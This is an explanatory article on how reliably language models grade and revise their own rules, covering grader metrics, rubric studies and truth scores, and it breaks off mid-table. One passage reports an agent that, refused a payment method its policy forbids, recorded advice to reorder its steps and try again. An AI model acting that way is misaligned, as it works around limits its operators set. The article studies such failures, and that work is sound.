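# Language models as graders of their own rules: how reliable and consistent self-checking is, and how it fails

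## What does it mean for a model to grade and revise its own rules?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write rules as well as answers. A rule is a general statement or criterion that should hold across many cases, such as a regularity in chemistry or a pattern that identifies malicious web traffic. Experts take a long time to check rules by hand, so developers often have a model check them too. The model scores each rule for correctness, and rules that score too low go back for rewriting.

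Computer security shows why people would want models to grade their own rules. The US National Vulnerability Database published more than 48,000 newly disclosed software flaws in 2025. Garg, Hager and colleagues (2026) report in *RuleForge* that the high-severity flaws alone were more than fifteen times as many as an internal team could write detection rules for. In response, they built a system at Amazon Web Services in which models write and grade the rules.

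The model that writes or rewrites a rule is the generator, and the model that scores it is the grader. When one model does both, this is called self-verification. It is inexpensive and needs no labelled data, but a model that gets a rule wrong may also grade it wrongly.

### The process

Details differ from system to system, but the steps are usually these:

1. The generator writes one or more candidate rules from a prompt, which may contain examples, a source document or only a topic.
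2. The grader reads each rule and returns a score, often between 0 and 1, with reasons in words.
3. Ordinary code compares the score with a pass mark, the score a rule must reach to stay as it is.
4. If the rule falls short, the code puts the score and the reasons into a new prompt for the generator.
5. The generator rewrites the rule.
6. The grader scores the new version.
7. The cycle ends when a version passes or the retries run out. Designers then have to decide whether to drop a rule that never passed, keep its best version or show it to a person.

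In RuleForge, the grader is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. It estimates two probabilities for each rule: that the rule misses some attacks, and that it detects something that merely accompanies the flaw. Subtracting each from one gives a sensitivity score, with a pass mark of 0.5, and a specificity score, with a pass mark of 0.7. RuleForge works on five candidate rules in parallel and rewrites each up to five times. The model that generates the rules is also a Claude model, which Garg and colleagues list as a possible source of bias.

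A pass mark can be a set of verdicts instead of a number. *KLEAR* (2026), which produces test questions for evaluating models in Korean, has a grader mark each question PASS, FAIL or UNCERTAIN on eleven criteria. Unless the question passes all eleven, it goes back to the generator with the reasons, and the generator can revise it only once. Because the criteria do not measure difficulty, a weaker model must also fail to answer the question.

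The process does not revise a false rule if the grader passes it. Suppose a model writes the rule "Whatever dissolves in water makes it conduct electricity." This is false because a current through a liquid needs mobile ions, and sugar dissolves without producing any, as LibreTexts' *Electrolytes and Nonelectrolytes* explains. OpenStax's *Electrolytes* gives ethanol as another example. If the grader scores the rule 0.85 and the pass mark is 0.8, the rule passes at step 3, so steps 4 to 7 never run, however many retries are allowed.

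If the grader had given 0.6 and mentioned sugar, the generator could have produced the true rule that "any ionic compound that dissolves in water makes it conduct electricity." Sugar and ethanol are not counterexamples to this rule because neither is ionic. The rule is narrower than it could be, since some non-ionic compounds, such as hydrogen chloride, also form ions in water.

### Where the method came from

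Most of the components of this method come from two 2022 papers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to answer a question, say whether an answer had flaws, write a critique and use it to improve the answer. The main task was summarising some aspect of a passage. They scored answers for flaws by dividing the probability the model gave to "Yes, this has flaws" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault, and only the larger models improved their answers by revising them.

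Saunders and colleagues found that models were better at telling a poor answer from a good one than at writing a critique that named the flaw, and they saw no clear sign of that gap closing with scale. This bears directly on step 4, because a low score can be right even when the reasons given with it miss the actual fault.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced Anthropic's method in December 2022. The method used 16 written principles about harmfulness. A model criticised its own response to a provocative prompt under one of these principles, drawn at random, and then rewrote the response. Each prompt went through four rounds, and the response didn't have to meet a set standard. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised responses were generally less harmful. For large models, leaving out the critique made little difference.

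In that work, people wrote the rules and the model revised its responses. Self-Refine (2023) ran a similar cycle using only prompting. Later work let models write the standards too. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces this development from *Constitutional AI* to agents that generate and update their own criteria.

### What "correct" means for different rules

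Testing a grader requires a reference label, which is the verdict counted as correct. The source of this label depends on the kind of rule the model wrote.

People decide whether commonsense if-then statements are correct. In *Can LLMs Reason with Rules?*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, then a leading model, write thousands of these rules, for example that someone allergic to a substance cannot eat a food containing it. GPT-4 criticised its own rules, then three human annotators checked the ones that passed and kept only those all three accepted. Correct here means roughly "sensible people agree that it follows", which allows exceptions, since a person with a mild allergy can still eat the food. The conductivity rule allows no exceptions, because "whatever" means that a single counterexample disproves it. A grader that does not know whether exceptions are allowed may give a score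 that is reasonable only under the wrong standard.

Patterns induced from data can be tested more firmly, by trying them on new data. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a few inputs and outputs and asked for the rule connecting them. For example, "select the smallest item" might fit two lists but fail on a third, while "select the first item" fits all three. The paper measured a rule by its accuracy on examples GPT-4 had not seen, and its stricter measure counted a task as solved only when the rule got all of them right.

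The number of unseen cases matters a good deal. In *RuleChef*, Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) had a model write text patterns to find personal details in court decisions. One pattern for quantities was right on both held-out passages it matched, but it also matched case numbers such as 1432/03. RuleChef discounts scores from so few cases by using the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of the true rate given the number of trials. With the usual 95% interval, two out of two comes to about 0.34 and 95 out of 100 to about 0.89.

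A detection rule runs on live events. One rule from RuleForge flags a web request if it goes to a particular page of a plug-in for the project-tracking software Jira and its query contains "../../", a sequence attackers use to access folders they should not reach. When a rule matches between 10 and 500 internet addresses, Garg and colleagues check those addresses against threat-intelligence records. The rule passes if more than 70% of them are listed as malicious. This test is imperfect because an attacker can be missing from the records, but it does not depend on the generator's own assessment of the rule.

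When a grader can't test rules on traffic, "correct" means something different. In *Studying Detection Rule Generation as a Unified Task* (2026), a grader compares two rules without reference answers or execution data. It considers faithfulness to the source description first, then technical correctness, then the absence of unsupported additions. A rule can do well on all three criteria and still miss real attacks if the description was poor.

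A rubric is a set of scoring criteria. Criteria aren't true or false in the ordinary sense, so a good rubric is one that ranks good work above bad. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) say a rubric should separate better responses from worse, cover the faults that models really commit, and keep working as models improve. They test each criterion by taking the share of a stronger model's responses that meet it and subtracting the share of a weaker model's. If four of the stronger model's five responses pass and one of the weaker model's three does, the difference is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. They delete any criterion with a difference below −0.10. They use pass rates because they think existing models cannot properly judge their own rubrics. To test a whole rubric, they compare its ranking of responses with the ranking from an expert's rubric.

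### Measuring a grader

The table puts the conductivity rule among nine others. All the grades are invented, and the pass mark is again 0.8.

| Rule | Grade | Reference label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melted ionic compounds conduct electricity | 0.95 | correct | accepted |
| Ice floats on liquid water | 0.92 | correct | accepted |
| Water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain than at sea level | 0.90 | correct | accepted |
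| Every metal conducts electricity | 0.88 | correct | accepted |
| Whatever dissolves in water makes it conduct electricity | 0.85 | incorrect (sugar) | accepted |
| Salt water freezes at a lower temperature than fresh water | 0.75 | correct | rejected |
| Every metal is solid at room temperature | 0.70 | incorrect (mercury) | rejected |
| Dissolving sugar in water raises its boiling point | 0.60 | correct | rejected |
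| Only metals conduct electricity | 0.40 | incorrect (graphite) | rejected |
| In a vacuum, heavier objects fall faster | 0.05 | incorrect | rejected |

The true-positive rate is the share of correct rules that the grader accepts. Four of the six correct rules pass, so it is 4/6, or 67%. The false-positive rate is the share of incorrect rules that the grader accepts, here 1/4, or 25%. Precision is the share of accepted rules that are correct, here 4/5, or 80%. Precision is the measure that matters to someone who sees only the accepted rules, and it depends on both the grader and the share of the generator's rules that were correct to begin with (60% in this batch).

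Unlike all of these figures, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the pass mark. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct rule has a higher grade than a randomly chosen incorrect one, and guessing would give 0.5. Six correct and four incorrect rules make 24 pairs. The incorrect conductivity rule is graded higher than two correct rules, and the incorrect rule about solid metals is graded higher than one. The grader orders the other 21 pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875.

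Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The five accepted rules have an average grade of 0.90, so if the grades are probabilities, these rules should be correct about 90% of the time. They are correct 80% of the time. The five rejected rules average 0.50 and are correct 40% of the time. The grader is therefore overconfident by ten percentage points in both groups. Expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size, which is 0.10 here.

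A grader can order rules well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every grade in the table would leave the AUROC at 0.875, but no rule would reach 0.8, so the generator would have to rewrite all ten.

### Truth, repetition and choice

People often call a grader "reliable" without saying whether they mean that its grades are correct, that it gives the same grade when it repeats the task, or that its grades are useful for choosing between versions.

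The table measures how often the grader agrees with the truth, but the raw percentage overstates how well it judges. The grader gives the right verdict on seven of the ten rules, but one that accepted half the rules at random would get five right on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that kappa was also lower than raw agreement for all 21 graders they tested. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human preferences on 85% of the pairs in one benchmark, with a kappa of 0.51.

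A grader that gives the conductivity rule 0.85 on every run is perfectly consistent but wrong every time. Norman and colleagues found a similar problem in two real graders, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both scored above 0.95 on test-retest reliability, which measures how well a grader agrees with its own earlier verdicts, yet they strongly favoured responses because of their place in the prompt. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports graders that scored 0.945 for ignoring changes that should not matter, such as length or format, but only 0.319 for responding to changes that should.

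Choosing between versions is another separate skill. Saunders and colleagues had noted that a model may seem to tell good answers from bad when it is partly telling easy questions from hard ones. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect on 5,000 prompts with four candidate responses each, using GPT-5 as the grader. The correlation between grades and reference scores was 0.47 across all responses, but 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Picking the top-graded response achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picking would have achieved.

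Ties caused much of the problem. The grader used only about 20 distinct scores, so two responses to the same prompt got the same grade about two-thirds of the time. If the false conductivity rule and its correction both score 0.85, the grades give no reason to keep the true one. When Landesberg had the same grader compare two responses side by side, ties fell from 60% to 4% of pairs and the captured improvement rose from 21% to 61%, though the set included some deliberately easy pairs. A pass mark, however, requires scoring each version separately.

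## How often are the rules a model approves in fact correct?

The most direct test dates from 2024, when Wang and colleagues published ULogic, the collection of commonsense if-then rules that GPT-4 wrote and criticised before human annotators checked them. To measure how much GPT-4's own check contributed, they took 100 rules from before the check, had GPT-4 accept or reject each one, and had people judge the same rules.

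### GPT-4's check of its own rules

Simple programs first removed about 22% of the candidate rules for faults of form. GPT-4 then read each remaining rule in plain English, answered True or False, and explained its answer. A rule passed if GPT-4 answered True. The prompt included one correct and one incorrect rule as examples, so that GPT-4 would not lean towards either answer. One incorrect example was that a person born in the season when a plant blooms can access that plant.

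People found 42 of the 100 rules valid. GPT-4 accepted 79, of which 40 were valid, and rejected 21, of which 19 were invalid.

| | GPT-4 accepted | GPT-4 rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid according to people | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| Invalid according to people | 39 | 19 | 58 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

GPT-4 accepted 40 of the 42 valid rules, a true-positive rate of 95%, and 39 of the 58 invalid ones, a false-positive rate of 67%. Of the 21 rules it rejected, 19 were invalid, whereas removing 21 at random would have caught about 12 invalid ones. Its approvals were much less reliable, since 51% of the rules it accepted were valid, compared with 42% before the check. Cohen's kappa between GPT-4 and the annotators works out at 0.25.

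Wang and colleagues call the check effective because it found those 19 invalid rules. That is fair for a low-effort filter before human review, which is how they used it. Without the human review, about half of the collection would have been wrong.

Because the sample is small, the 95% Wilson interval for the false-positive rate is wide, from about 54% to 78%. Even at the low end, the model would approve most invalid rules.

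The human standard was also strict, because the ULogic procedure required all three annotators to find a rule both clear and logically sound. If each annotator independently accepted 80% of rules, the three would unanimously accept only 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The annotators were online workers who had passed three test cases and spent about half a minute on each judgement. Some of the 39 "invalid" rules that GPT-4 accepted may therefore have been badly worded or debatable rather than false.

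The acceptance rates for the whole collection are similar to the rate in the sample. Annotators accepted 54% of the rules about where things are located or come from, 53% of those about how objects interact, 49% of those about people's needs, and 48% of those about what a person can do with an object. The lowest rate, 37%, was for rules about whether one thing can access another, given limits of place, time or physical condition. All the rules had been through GPT-4's check. GPT-4 then reworded some of them to add variety, which may have introduced new errors.

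### Accepting a rule and rejecting its opposite

A grader that answers "True" to almost everything will do well on correct rules. Wang and colleagues designed a second test that such a grader would fail. They selected 1,104 ULogic rules they had verified themselves and made an opposite for each by negating its conclusion. The allergy rule, for example, became the claim that an allergic person can eat the food. A model got credit for a rule only if it accepted the original and rejected the opposite. Always answering "True" would score zero, and tossing a coin would score 25% on average. The researchers averaged the results over five wordings of the question.

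GPT-4 did best overall of the three OpenAI models tested, but people did better. GPT-4 and one of the two GPT-3.5 models were clearly better at rules with positive conclusions ("can eat") than at rules with negative ones ("cannot eat"). Asking GPT-4 to reason before answering reduced this bias but also lowered its scores for both kinds of rule. People and models both did worse as the number of facts in the premise rose from one to four, and the models fell further behind.

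GPT-4 also rejected some rules that the researchers counted as correct. One was that if a person's job requires a skill, and cooking a certain food requires the same skill, then the person can cook that food. GPT-4 answered False because cooking also takes knowledge of recipes and techniques. The objection is reasonable if the rule allows no exceptions.

The test leaves out an important case, in which a general rule and its opposite are both false. For instance, it is false that everything that dissolves in water makes it conduct electricity, and also false that nothing that dissolves does. A good grader would reject both statements, but because every original rule in the test was correct, a model could get a perfect score without ever having to reject both a rule and its opposite.

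Stronger models may have less trouble with negation and length. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested reasoning from generalisations that allow exceptions. Models that scored above 90% overall generally handled negation well, and they were stable on longer arguments. GPT-4o models were an exception, falling to chance or below on three kinds of argument involving negation when the prompt contained no examples. These results only partly update the ULogic findings, because the models judged whether a conclusion follows from a generalisation, not whether the generalisation is true.

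### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have repeated the ULogic self-check with a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent experiment had models review rules that a different model had written. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that save lessons from past tasks, such as how to handle a customer's request under a shop's policies. Two models attempted each task, a third wrote lessons from their attempts, and the first two then voted on each lesson. People labelled the lessons as correct or incorrect.

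About 80% of the lessons were correct before any review. Each reviewer alone accepted 88% to 90% of the correct lessons and 32% to 40% of the incorrect ones, so 90% to 92% of the accepted lessons were correct. Requiring both reviewers to approve a lesson raised that share to 96.5%. Together they accepted only 12% of the incorrect lessons, but they also rejected 18% of the correct ones. If the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, both would accept about 13% of the incorrect lessons (0.40 × 0.32), which is close to the observed 12%.

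A false-positive rate of 32% to 40% is much lower than GPT-4's 67%, but newer models are only one possible reason. The reviewers had not written the lessons, and they could consult the full records of four attempts at the task, whereas GPT-4 had only its general knowledge.

Zhu and colleagues also studied an agent that writes lessons from its own attempt and stores them without review. On a set of retail tasks with at least one failed attempt, 22% of the stored lessons endorsed a mistake the agent had made. With several models and a unanimous vote, the figure was 5%. In one illustration of such a mistake, the agent is not allowed to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate. It tries to, is refused, and records the advice to reorder the steps and try again.

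For detection rules, a 2026 model agrees with experts nearly as often as they agree with each other. *Studying Detection Rule Generation as a Unified Task* had three security experts and GPT-5.6 Sol compare the same 270 pairs of rules. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with each expert on 77% to 86% of the pairs, and the experts agreed with one another on 81% to 85%. The generated rules came from a different model, Qwen3.8-27B. Because the rules were judged in pairs, the results don't show how often GPT-5.6 Sol would approve a bad rule on its own. They do suggest that the generated rules were still worse than human ones, since the fitted scores imply that GPT-5.6 Sol would choose the original human-written rule over one from the best generation method about 73% of the time.

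The share of rules that are correct before grading also affects precision, and it varies widely. *DEVAL* (2025) had a model write ten transformation rules for each of several tasks and asked people to assess them. The annotators found 71.4% of the rules reasonable as descriptions, but only 38.6% formally correct. Nearly a third were trivial because the transformation changed nothing. If a grader accepted exactly the rules that looked reasonable, at most 54% of them would be correct, even if they included every correct rule.

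At the other extreme, *Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte* (2026) collected 977 rewrite rules that several models had written for Halide, a programming language for image processing. A rewrite rule replaces one expression with an equivalent one, such as x + 0 with x. A solver, which checks rules mathematically, found only 36 incorrect. A grader that approved all 977 without reading them would have been right 96% of the time. A high share of correct rules among those a grader approves is therefore weak evidence that it grades well, unless we also know what share were correct before grading.

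### Working out what a rule implies

To grade a rule, a model often has to apply it to particular cases. In 2023, Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-4 was much better at proposing rules than at applying them.

Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on four sets of tasks. In one of them, MiniSCAN, each task gives 14 examples of commands in invented words with their translations, and asks for the grammar that connects them. When an ordinary parsing program applied GPT-4's grammars to new commands, it solved more than 80% of the tasks completely, but GPT-4 solved almost none when it applied the same grammars itself. The rules were mostly good, but GPT-4 could not follow them reliably. GPT-4 was also worse than ordinary software at applying its rules in the other three sets of tasks, though by a smaller margin.

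The same weakness appeared when GPT-4 checked and revised its own rules. With up to three rounds and five candidate rules per round, it solved none of the MiniSCAN tasks and 52% of the tasks about lists of numbers, compared with 85% and 61% when software did the checking. The difference is not due only to the quality of the feedback, because GPT-4 also had to produce the final answers in the self-checking version.

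Accurate feedback did not always lead to a good revision either. Qiu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to add exceptions to a rule instead of trying a new idea. In one case, "remove the value 2" became "remove the value 6 if it is there, and otherwise remove 2". If the first idea was entirely wrong, adding exceptions could not fix it.

A grader that misapplies a rule can miss a counterexample. If the rule is "select the smallest item" and an example turns the list 5, 3, 8 into 5, the grader may miss the conflict and approve the rule. It could instead see a conflict where there is none and reject a correct rule. When there are no examples, the grader also has to come up with test cases. To reject the false conductivity rule, it has to think of sugar and then work out that sugar water does not conduct. Qiu and colleagues supplied the cases, so their experiments tested only how well models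 apply rules.

Models from 2025 seem to follow their own rules more closely. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows how some coloured grids change, and the model must state the rule and give the result for a new grid. In more than 90% of the cases examined, the model's answer matched its stated rule. This is an easier test than the one GPT-4 failed, because each model gave its rule and answer together and could have fitted one to the other.

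A model can apply a rule faithfully even when the rule is wrong. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the numbers that stood for their colours, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. A grader that checked the rule only against the examples would have approved it.

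Beger and colleagues also found that models can state the right rule and still give wrong answers. At the same reasoning setting and without programming tools, o3's accuracy fell from 77% to 6% when it received the grids as images instead of text. Yet a substantial share of the models' rules for images captured the intended idea. The models had particular trouble reading the size of a grid from an image. A wrong result in a test case may therefore come from misreading the case rather than from a bad rule.

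Correct predictions don't prove that a rule is correct either. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes earlier experiments, called MIRAGE, in which models often got new examples right but could not recover the general rule. If a grader tests a rule by answering new cases itself, it may get them right without using the rule, and its success would then not be evidence about the rule.

### Scoring criteria written by models

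Rubrics are judged by whether they lead to the right decisions. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of responses in which people had already chosen the better one. Experts wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the responses, usually as four to six yes-or-no questions. Seven models then chose between the responses under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the experts' rubric.

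The seven models averaged 50% accuracy with no rubric, 56% with a self-written rubric and 83% with the experts' rubric. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, for example, scored 51.5%, 54.6% and 82.9%. The gap between self-written and expert rubrics ranged from 22 to 28 percentage points. Chen and colleagues use these results in their survey to state that human-written rubrics improve accuracy by 27% on average, meaning 27 percentage points.

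The pairs were deliberately hard. In many of them, the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident, which explains why models without a rubric did no better than guessing. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs.

In one example of a faulty rubric, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric required the response to point out the missing information and request it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so the grader preferred a response that used an assumed rate of 3% to one that requested the rate.

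Zhang and colleagues also compared the models' criteria directly with the experts'. Across five methods of generating rubrics, the models' criteria covered only 26% to 54% of the experts', and 54% to 76% of the models' criteria matched none of the experts'. An unmatched criterion may still be good. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models' rubrics tended to be generic and underspecified, but that greater similarity to a human rubric did not always lead to better evaluation.

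Two rounds of refining the rubrics did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 46.7% to 45.7%, and Gemini 3 Flash's went from 58.0% to 58.2%. Even with expert rubrics, some graders noted that a response broke a required criterion and chose it anyway.

A poor rubric can also make a grader less accurate than having no rubric. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which rubrics generated by a simple method lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, another test of graders, from 55.6% to 42.9%.

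*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) studied whether different models would apply the same rubric in the same way, using a method called GER-Eval. Five models from 2024 wrote criteria for chat responses, dialogue, news summaries and biomedical summaries, then scored texts against them. The study measured consistency within a model by comparing its scores with and without scored examples in the prompt. The paper describes this consistency as strong, with agreement typically between 70% and 90%. In the full results, however, agreement ranged from 41% to 92% and reached 70% in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

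Agreement across models depended on the subject. Siro and colleagues had other models apply rubrics written by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when graders give identical scores and near 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. For dialogue, agreement was 0.73 to 0.81 on Llama's criteria and 0.40 to 0.78 on GPT-4o's. For biomedical summaries, it was below 0.2 on every criterion. Chen and colleagues summarise the study as showing that rubrics are consistent within a model but not across models, which fits the biomedical results much better than the dialogue results.

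The models also agreed poorly with people about biomedical text. Even when they used human-written criteria, their scores correlated with human scores at −0.09 to 0.30, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for dialogue.

In GER-Eval, 80% or more of a model's distinct criteria often matched human ones, while in RubricBench most had no match. The results probably differ because the rubrics had different purposes. GER-Eval asked for criteria that apply to a whole type of text, such as coherence or relevance, which models can readily produce. RubricBench needed criteria for a single prompt, such as noticing that the interest rate is missing.

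## Can a model tell which of its own factual statements are true?

Most research on self-verification uses questions with known answers, such as the capital of France, because few people disagree about those answers, while they can disagree about whether a rule allows exceptions. This research is far more extensive than the research on rules, and it also explains where a grader's score comes from.

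### Ways to get a truth score

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) introduced a common score called P(True). The model first proposes an answer to a question. It then gets a second prompt containing the question, the proposed answer and a request to judge whether that answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" as its next token (a word or part of a word).

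Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, computes P(True) from the model's raw scores for the two words. If these are T for "True" and F for "False", then:

P(True) = e^T / (e^T + e^F)

For example, if T = 2 and F = 0.5, P(True) is 0.82. Saunders and colleagues built their score for flaws the same way.

A simpler method is to have the model state its confidence as a number out of 100, so that 85 becomes a score of 0.85. Some researchers have the model choose a phrase instead, from "very low" to "very high", and convert the phrases to evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. Companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal its token probabilities, so a stated number may be the only score a developer can get.

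The likelihood of the answer itself requires no second question. A model writes one token at a time and gives each a probability, p₁ to p_N for an answer of N tokens. Phalod uses two versions:

LL-SUM = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N

LL-AVG = LL-SUM / N

Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product, which corresponds to LL-SUM, is 0.36. Their geometric mean, which corresponds to LL-AVG, is 0.71. LL-SUM penalises long answers because each extra token multiplies the product by a number below one. For a multiple-choice question, the code calculates a value s for each option and converts it into a share by dividing e^s by the sum of e^s over all the options. The largest share is the model's confidence in its answer.

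Likelihood does not suit rules well, because a rule has no fixed list of alternatives to compare it with. Likelihood also varies with wording, so a clumsily worded true rule may score below a fluently worded false one. P(True) and stated confidence numbers suit rules better because the model is asked about the claim rather than its wording.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, could use P(True) to separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones on trivia, arithmetic and code. Its scores were well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, but less so without them. The model also judged an answer better after seeing several of its other attempts at the same question. But the models tended to find their own answers more plausible than other statements, which made those answers harder to judge.

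Those were mostly base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as chat assistants. Chat training makes calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and chat versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions, asking them to score each of the four options. For the chat versions, the calibration error averages 0.29 with P(True) and 0.61 with a stated percentage. Only one option in four was correct, so the models gave high percentages to many wrong answers.

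Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also changed who appeared to have given the answer. When an answer appeared in the model's turn, its P(True) was 0.16 higher on average than when the same answer appeared in the user's turn, and the stated percentage was 18 points higher. The model had not chosen these answers, so their position alone raised the score. A developer can reduce this effect by presenting a rule to the grader as if a user had written it.

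### Slips and misconceptions

Self-verification takes an extra call to the model, so it is worth using only if it works better than likelihood, which takes almost no extra computation. In May 2026, Phalod tested this with five small open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on two benchmarks. ARC-Challenge has difficult questions that require knowledge and reasoning, and TruthfulQA has questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception.

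The code picked the option with the highest LL-AVG as the model's answer, rather than having the model write one, and the model then gave that answer a P(True) score. The table shows the AUROC of each score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | ARC: LL-AVG | ARC: P(True) | ARC: LL-SUM | TruthfulQA: LL-AVG | TruthfulQA: P(True) | TruthfulQA: LL-SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
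| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

Self-verification raised Qwen-7B's AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.593 to 0.667 on TruthfulQA, where LL-SUM did better without a second model call. LL-SUM can pick different answers from LL-AVG, so its comparison with self-verification is not exact. On TruthfulQA, TinyLlama and DeepSeek did worse with self-verification under both prompts that Phalod tried, which differed only in their opening sentence. Qwen-1.5B did worse under one prompt (0.548) and about the same as LL-AVG under the other (0.620).

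These differences matter to a developer who keeps only the high-scoring answers. On ARC-Challenge, about 40% of Qwen-7B's answers were wrong, but only 12% were wrong in the half with the highest P(True). On TruthfulQA, keeping the top half reduced the error rate from 47% to 35%. To keep errors to at most 10% of accepted answers, the developer could accept 46% of the answers on ARC-Challenge but only 0.3% on TruthfulQA.

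One explanation is that self-verification catches slips more easily than misconceptions. A slip is a mistake on something the model usually gets right. If it gets a kind of sum right nine times in ten, a second look will probably expose an error in the first attempt. A misconception is a false claim the model learned from its training text. That text makes the model likely to give the claim as an answer and also likely to judge it "True" when checking.

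TinyLlama's result on TruthfulQA fits this explanation. Its AUROC was 0.363, which means that its wrong answers usually got higher scores than its right ones. A model that simply couldn't recognise the truth would have an AUROC of about 0.5. Popular misconceptions would push it below that by making wrong answers look better than right ones.

Phalod treats this as an interpretation, not a demonstrated cause. The two benchmarks differ in several ways, so comparing them does not cleanly separate reasoning errors from false beliefs. The way the code picked answers may also have made self-verification look better on ARC-Challenge. LL-AVG is a crude way to choose answers, so Qwen-7B may have detected errors that it would not have made if it had written the answers itself. TinyLlama and DeepSeek got only about 28% of the ARC-Challenge questions right, so their poor results there may reflect a lack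 of knowledge.

The false conductivity rule could come from either kind of error. If a model based the rule only on salt, it might generate sugar as a counterexample when grading it. If the claim often appeared in its training text without exceptions, the model would probably approve the rule.

### Checking a fact before being able to state it

The idea that a model can usefully grade itself assumes a generation-verification gap, meaning that it checks answers better than it produces them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three such gaps:

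- The factual gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it. "Is Paris the capital of France?" is easier than "What is the capital of France?"
- The computational gap exists because checking a solution can take less work than finding one. A completed sudoku is quick to check but may be slow to solve.
- The aesthetic gap is the difference between recognising good work and producing it. A model may prefer a stronger model's essay to its own without being able to write one as good.

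Davidson and colleagues studied the factual gap by teaching models 150 invented facts, which could not have been in their earlier training. One was that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten sentences expressing each fact and trained eight open models on these sentences, a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. During training, they asked each model to name the cure, to confirm the right cure and to reject a wrong one. Their checking score averages the results of the last two tests, so a model that accepts everything gets 50%.

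The models learned to check the invented facts before they could state them. At some points in training, a model could check the facts with accuracy well above chance but state almost none of them. More training usually closed this gap, although it never closed for one small model, Phi-4 Mini. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly.

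The researchers then replaced the old answer with a new one in every training sentence and continued training. The models soon stated only the new answer, but when asked to check, they accepted both. Nothing in the new sentences indicated that the old answer was now false. A grader in this state could approve both an outdated rule and its replacement.

To see whether large commercial models behave similarly, Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models, all released earlier in 2026. The questions were about closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The false statements were close to the truth, such as a closing price that was off by up to 2%. These are averages over the three subjects:

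| Model | Reasoning effort | Stated the right answer | Accepted true statements | Accepted false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | low | 45% | 82% | 36% |
| GPT 5.4 | medium | 45% | 90% | 39% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | low | 30% | 71% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | medium | 31% | 91% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 65% | 82% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | medium | 64% | 86% | 16% |

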